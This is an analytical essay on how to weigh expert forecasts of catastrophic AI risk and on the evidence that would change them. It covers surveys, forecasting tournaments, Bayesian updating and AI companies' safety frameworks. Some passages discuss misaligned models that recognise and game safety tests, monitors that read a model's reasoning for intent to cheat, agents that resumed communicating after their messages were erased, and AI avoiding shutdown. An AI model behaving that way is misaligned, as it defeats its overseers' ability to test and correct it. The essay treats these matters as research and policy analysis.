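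A survey's assumptions can influence the answers. In some questions of its 2023 survey, AI Impacts told researchers to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part after reading the questions. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His objection has some force, because two people who give the same estimate may be imagining unrelated disasters.

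The answers a survey offers also matter. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, criticised a LEAP question that made people choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, with no "none of these" option. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could not answer accurately.

### Who answers

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and 2,778 replied, or about 14%. In an invented example with the same response rate, 200 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI and 800 are not. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others reply, the survey gets 60 replies from worried researchers and 80 from the rest. Worried researchers then make up 43% of the sample but only 20% of the field.

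The bias could also go the other way, and we can't tell which from the response rate alone. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suspected that such surveys attract junior researchers, who get less email, and people who are keen to be heard. AI Impacts had invited more people from more conferences than before to improve its sample, but she criticised it for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences.

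The Delphi study had similar problems. Of the 826 invited people whom Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. Letting experts rate only the risks they knew about made their answers better informed, but it may also have raised the ratings, because people often specialise in a risk that worries them.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, while the other expects advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

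Academics gave an average rating of 3.27 to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and safety researchers gave 1.57, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The academics leaned slightly towards agreeing, but a panel with equal numbers of both groups would average 2.42 and lean towards disagreeing. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

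Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the main argument that AI might resist human control, or had only heard of it. Field thinks better explanations of such ideas would help. But people who doubt the risk have little reason to study it, so they may know little because they are unconcerned, rather than being unconcerned because they know little.

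### Causes that nobody listed

Surveys and risk models usually divide a danger into a list of causes, and people pay too little attention to what the list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. They varied which causes the diagrams included, how much detail they gave and how they grouped the causes.

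People were "quite insensitive" to missing causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people shown a full diagram attribute 25% of failures to the battery, 20% to the fuel system, 45% to the starter, ignition and vandals, and 10% to everything else. If the diagram omits the starter, ignition and vandals, "everything else" should rise to 55%. People who don't notice the missing causes will leave it near 10% and give most of the 45% to the battery and fuel system.

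The same could happen with AI. In the 2020 survey of safety researchers, the median share for "other scenarios" was 20%, but respondents may have given the five named scenarios too much weight and this category too little. AI researchers also have less experience to draw on than drivers, who can remember earlier breakdowns.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when the diagram split it in two. The 2020 survey split misaligned AI into three scenarios, which may account for some of the 50% that respondents assigned to misaligned AI. This weakens the survey's evidence that misalignment outweighs misuse and war. The Delphi study may have understated biological weapons and cyberattacks by putting them into one category.

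### How accurate past forecasts were

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates also varied within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

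Nobody can check those numbers yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Forecasters had clearly underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the average probabilities they had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
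| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, though it still did not beat the trend rule.

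More recent AI forecasts have a mixed record. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), but 20 points too low on Cybench, the set of hacking problems. LEAP's forecasters disagree about what comes next. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, their median forecasts were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems.

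Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores, but they overestimated its practical help in the 2025 biology trial. They expected about five times as many novices with AI help to finish the core tasks as actually did. A risk estimate depends on both test scores and practical help.

If LEAP's experts are also underestimating AI progress, correcting that would raise their risk estimates, but not enormously. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Leaving out moderate progress for simplicity, a forecaster who accepts those figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 3.6%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60% would bring the risk to 6.8%. That increase is large for a policymaker, but far too small to explain disagreements of a hundredfold or more.

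### Why short-term accuracy proves little

In the XPT, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risks by 2100, so their track records are little help in choosing between the high and low estimates.

Scoring rules are also bad at detecting mistakes about rare events. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Their scores differ by only 0.0001, although their forecasts differ 10,000-fold. On an everyday question where the event happens, forecasts of 60% and 70% score 0.16 and 0.09, a difference 700 times as large. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates the risk of rare disasters can therefore have an excellent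 record.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculated that the more accurate forecaster would need around a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million.

The logarithmic score gives forecasters an infinite penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this encourages unsure forecasters to choose the top of their range. But a high answer isn't always an exaggeration, since someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million should say about 0.5%, the average of the two.

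Another problem with long-term questions is that nobody will know the answers for decades, and nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. The XPT's organisers partly addressed this by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. This works only if more effort brings people closer to the truth. Otherwise, participants may do just as well by copying a well-known earlier median forecast.

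### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the XPT with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

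At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

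The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement probably did not come mainly from misunderstanding. They also agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to become the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

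These differences rested on more general assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven others to extinction. Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

One of the best questions they found was whether an organisation such as METR would discover, by 2030, that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

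The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about when severe harm might come and how severe it would be. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship would not count if most people survived, so the result is weak evidence about the political pathway.

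The project had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show what experts in general believe. It gives stronger evidence that more discussion alone won't settle the question.

### Whether anyone should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a forecast, and argue that all three fail here. Forecasters have no similar past events to count. They also have no reliable theory of the kind that lets scientists estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. The third way is personal judgement, but nobody has a relevant track record. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts what people do, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet this standard.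 The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, likewise told CNN that anyone giving such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

Lohn's main objection is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. One expert may have strong evidence, with 25% pointing towards catastrophe and 75% against it. Another may have almost no evidence, with 0.1% pointing towards catastrophe, 0.3% against it and 99.6% unknown. Both could report a 25% probability. Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, which would let a minister tell these two experts apart.

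These criticisms apply more to some pathways than others. Lohn notes that cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to collect statistics. Coups and epidemics also have a historical record, though AI might change how often they happen. A takeover by misaligned AI has no precedent, so estimates of it depend much more on judgement.

People who refuse to use probabilities still have to judge the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If forecasts are unreliable, critics can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. He favoured policies that make sense across a range of estimates. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that writing down probabilities lets people check who has been right about AI progress. This works for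 short-term questions but helps much less with extinction.

The estimates are too uncertain to support fine distinctions, such as a claim that one pathway is 3% more likely than another, but many decisions don't require that precision. For example, one sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion in damage. It is worth buying if the chance without it is above 0.2%, so an analyst who says 1% and another who says 20% should both support it. If the safeguard cost $50 billion, the chance would have to be above 10%, and the choice would depend on which analyst was right.

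## What evidence would change the weights?

Suppose an analyst gives a pathway a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for working out how far a new observation should move that figure, and it is easiest to apply to odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. If the observation is three times as likely when the pathway will cause a catastrophe as when it won't, the odds triple to 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a 25% chance.

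That factor of three is the likelihood ratio. If the observation is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%, even if the observation is alarming. For example, almost everyone expects next year's models to beat this year's on hacking tests, so a new record should change little unless the improvement is larger than expected.

Even a dramatic incident may justify only a small update. Suppose that before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an analyst put the probability that loss of control was a real danger at 10%. The analyst thought such an incident was 90% likely that year if the danger was real and 60% likely if it wasn't, since careless testing could also cause one. The ratio of those likelihoods is 1.5, so the attack should raise the 10% estimate to about 14%. An analyst who had thought such an incident would almost never happen unless the danger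 was real should raise the estimate much more.

A year without an incident would have lowered the analyst's estimate to 2.7%. The two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each result was (63% and 37%), average 10%, which was her original estimate. This weighted average always equals the original estimate, so an analyst who expects next year's news to raise her estimate on balance should raise it now.

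### Finding informative questions

Forecasters can use the same arithmetic in advance to choose which questions to ask. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure a question's value of information by how much its answer would reduce uncertainty on average:

value = *H*(*p*) − *q* × *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀)

Here *p* is the current probability of a catastrophe, *q* is the chance that the answer is yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50% chance and zero for a certainty. The table compares two invented questions, both starting from *p* = 10%.

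| | Dramatic question | Ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 1% | 50% |
| Probability of catastrophe after a yes | 60% | 15% |
| Probability of catastrophe after a no | 9.5% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| Value of information | 0.011 bits | 0.021 bits |

The ordinary question is nearly twice as useful as the dramatic one. A yes to the dramatic question would be far stronger evidence, but we will almost certainly never get one.

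The Forecasting Research Institute looked for valuable questions about AI by building "conditional trees", branching sets of events that would each change a forecast. Between May 2022 and October 2023, its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would significantly change their estimate. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming an earlier event on the tree had happened.

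The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how a yes or a no would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

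No single question on the list would come close to settling the argument about extinction. The best one, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, provided only 6.3% of the maximum possible value. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, provided 0.3%.

Forecasters can also disagree about whether an event should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. In the study, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems first deprived many people of basic rights or services. A reader objected that such a "warning shot", an early disaster that shows AI is more dangerous than people thought, might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. They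 added that in their separate project with sceptical and worried forecasters, the worried group expected a lower risk after warning shots that killed many people or did great damage.

This method takes a lot of work, and the institute suggested that language models could do some of it. Dai and colleagues tested eight models by having them propose one question about each of 293 events on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. They then measured how far the market price moved when the answer became known. Even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing, which is needed because prices fluctuate anyway and the measure counts every movement as information. More capable models did better, so models newer than those tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, may be more useful.

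### What to look for on each pathway

Observations are most useful when people who give a pathway a high weight and those who give it a low weight would predict different results.

| Pathway | Would raise its weight | Would lower its weight | Who could produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Progress keeps speeding up while computing power and human staff stay fixed | Progress slows once computing power stops growing, although AI does most of the research | AI companies, with outside auditors |
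| Manipulation | In field trials, chatbots change votes or other costly choices for months | Effects fade, or rival chatbots cancel them out | Universities and AI companies |
| Political power | Officials or courts try to stop a leader's illegal order, and AI systems carry it out anyway | Courts and elections still remove leaders who have AI-equipped forces | Courts, election observers and democracy researchers |
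| Cyberattacks and weapons | Current models greatly help people in laboratory trials, or defeat networks with live defenders | Large trials find little benefit, and defenders stop most AI-led attacks | Government institutes, AI companies and independent laboratories |
| Loss of control | Unauthorised behaviour returns after developers have tried to correct it, perhaps better hidden | Outside testers cannot provoke the behaviour again over many months | AI companies, outside evaluators and the victims of attacks |

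Some of this evidence would be hard to collect. A simple field trial would need about 39,000 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in a close two-candidate vote. Ballots are secret, so the researchers would also have to rely on what people told them about their votes.

A null result from a small trial is weak evidence against an effect. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Someone who thought such a doubling was 50% likely before the trial should still have thought it about 40% likely after a null result. If the trial had been large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the doubling, the same result should have lowered their estimate to below 10%.

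Researchers can't run experiments on coups, so evidence about political power has to come from real confrontations. These are rare, and governments that buy AI for repression were often repressive already, which makes it hard to isolate AI's effect. However, one of the institute's questions provides a measurable test, which is whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will do one of several things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limiting internet access for over 10% of the population for three months or more. This question had the second-highest value of those compared, but a leader who entrenched himself in smaller steps could stay below all of its thresholds.

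Loss of control would be much more worrying if a company retrained a model to stop an unwanted behaviour, confirmed that it had stopped, and then found it again in a different setting. OpenAI's agents were communicating again a day after testing resumed in July, but that is weaker evidence because OpenAI had mostly just erased their messages.

### How late an observer would notice an acceleration

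Even a real acceleration would be hard to recognise at first. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would have to see to distinguish an intelligence explosion from steady progress. To make her task as easy as possible, they assumed that she sees every improvement as it arrives, knows how often they arrived at first, and knows exactly how much each one would speed up research in an explosion. They also assumed that any acceleration begins with the first improvement. She decides once, after a number of improvements she chose in advance, and accepts a 5% chance of mistaking steady progress for an explosion and a 5% chance of the reverse.

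The example uses the growth model's illustrative values for λ and β, 1.40 and 1.01, which differ by 0.39. An improvement that makes software 10% better then raises the logarithm of the pace of research by

ℓ = 0.39 × ln 1.1 = 0.037

or just under 4% in ordinary terms. When ℓ is small, the number of improvements she needs is approximately

*n* = (12*z*²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

where *z* is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. This gives 3.19 / 0.111 = 28.6, so she needs 29 improvements.

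Improvements first arrive at about 1.6 a month, which would double software quality every 4.5 months if the pace stayed constant. But the wait for each improvement is on average 3.6% shorter than the last. The 29 waits add up to 11.2 months, out of an expected 17.0 months before software quality becomes infinite in the model. An exact calculation gives 30 improvements in 11.4 months, leaving 5.6 months. By then the software is about 17 times as good as at the start, and improvements are arriving three times as fast.

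Chance makes the acceleration hard to detect for most of that time. The first ten improvements take about 15% less time on average than they would at a steady pace, but random variation in the gaps between them typically changes the total by about 32%. The size of the improvements also matters.

| Each improvement makes software | Improvements needed | Expected time until the decision | Expected time left |
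|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

A real observer would have a harder task. If she didn't know the starting pace, Li and colleagues think she would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved it. With 10% improvements, she would need about 46, leaving her roughly three months. If she also didn't know how strong the acceleration would be, and had to detect even a very slight one, no fixed number of observations would be enough.

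She would also have to decide what counts as an improvement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, then withdrew three after someone found a sign error. Anyone who counted the manuscripts before the withdrawal would have included those three as discoveries.

The improvement sizes are invented, and a company might notice a speed-up sooner than in the model, since it can measure much more than the dates of improvements. But UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has admitted that it did not always promptly recognise when development of its AI models had sped up significantly, and that it might miss this in future.

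### Tests that no longer separate the possibilities

Safety tests are less informative when a model can tell it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned. An aligned model passes a safety test 95% of the time, and a misaligned one passes 30% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment to 3.4%, and a failure raises it to 61%. Now suppose a misaligned model recognises the test 90% of the time and always passes when it does. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment only to 9.8%, and a failure raises it only to 13%.

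Reading a model's written reasoning can recover some of the lost information. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. This evidence may therefore become less reliable as the danger grows.

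Tests also stop being useful once models pass nearly all of them, as they now do with AISI's longest cyber tasks. Harder tests help for a while, but they are slow to build, and comparing human and AI completion times requires people to do the tasks too.

### What laboratories could publish

Some of the missing evidence about self-improvement already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

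The comparison between the current 9% and the 15% threshold depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. The threshold is 1 divided by the product of two numbers: the return to research effort, taken as 1, and the response of the index to more efficient software, taken as 6.5. The return is 1 because the paper assumes that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. But the paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure, and everything else unchanged, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the current 9% would already exceed it.

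Other missing data could move the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. If the share is now large, research effort has grown much faster than threefold a year, and the return to that effort is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore want companies to publish how much computing power they use to train models, run experiments and run AI researchers, and how many human researchers they employ. They also propose an experiment that would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper version would vary the number of AI workers instead of human ones. Companies could also ask managers, at almost no cost, how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both, though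 their guesses would be much weaker evidence than an experiment.

Two of these economists acknowledged in a note for METR that companies had released a lot of useful data in the previous six months. Companies could publish most of the other figures the economists want without revealing how their models work, although rivals could still learn something from a company's spending.

### Thresholds as commitments about evidence

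AI companies' safety frameworks specify in advance how the companies will respond to certain evidence. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. A company that decides this beforehand has less room to explain away an inconvenient result when a valuable product is nearly ready.

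The standard of proof matters as much as the threshold. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out a danger will have more false alarms than one that waits for proof, but it will also act earlier. That trade-off is sensible when proof might come too late.

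Anthropic went further in November 2026 with a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which the company declared the threshold met based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two judgements are compatible. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold, so waiting for a clear measurement could have taken a long time.

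Other thresholds are hard to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and the Critical one extremely high, and finds it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide. It adds that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work, which the High threshold might miss.

A company can also remove a threshold. Zvi recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical level for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, so no result on persuasion now triggers that framework's rules. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on legal requirements, does have risk tiers for harmful manipulation and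 loss of control.

Competition has weakened some of the commitments that remain. In 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune. Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The same evidence of danger can now lead to different decisions depending on how close a rival is.

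Anthropic also sets goals with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal system that finds ways round Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic set a target of January 2027, with "moderate confidence", and finished in October 2026. Outsiders can check a goal like this more easily than a vague promise, but it doesn't specify what evidence would make Anthropic stop.

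Who judges the evidence also matters. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

In practice, both companies became more cautious later in 2026. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or release, and it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and planned to extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. The company said the delay was unrelated to any incident. These steps are substantial, but they are voluntary, and either company could reverse them.

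OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that all companies share a set of thresholds and prove they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each one. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own scores, because they come from its internal code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed.
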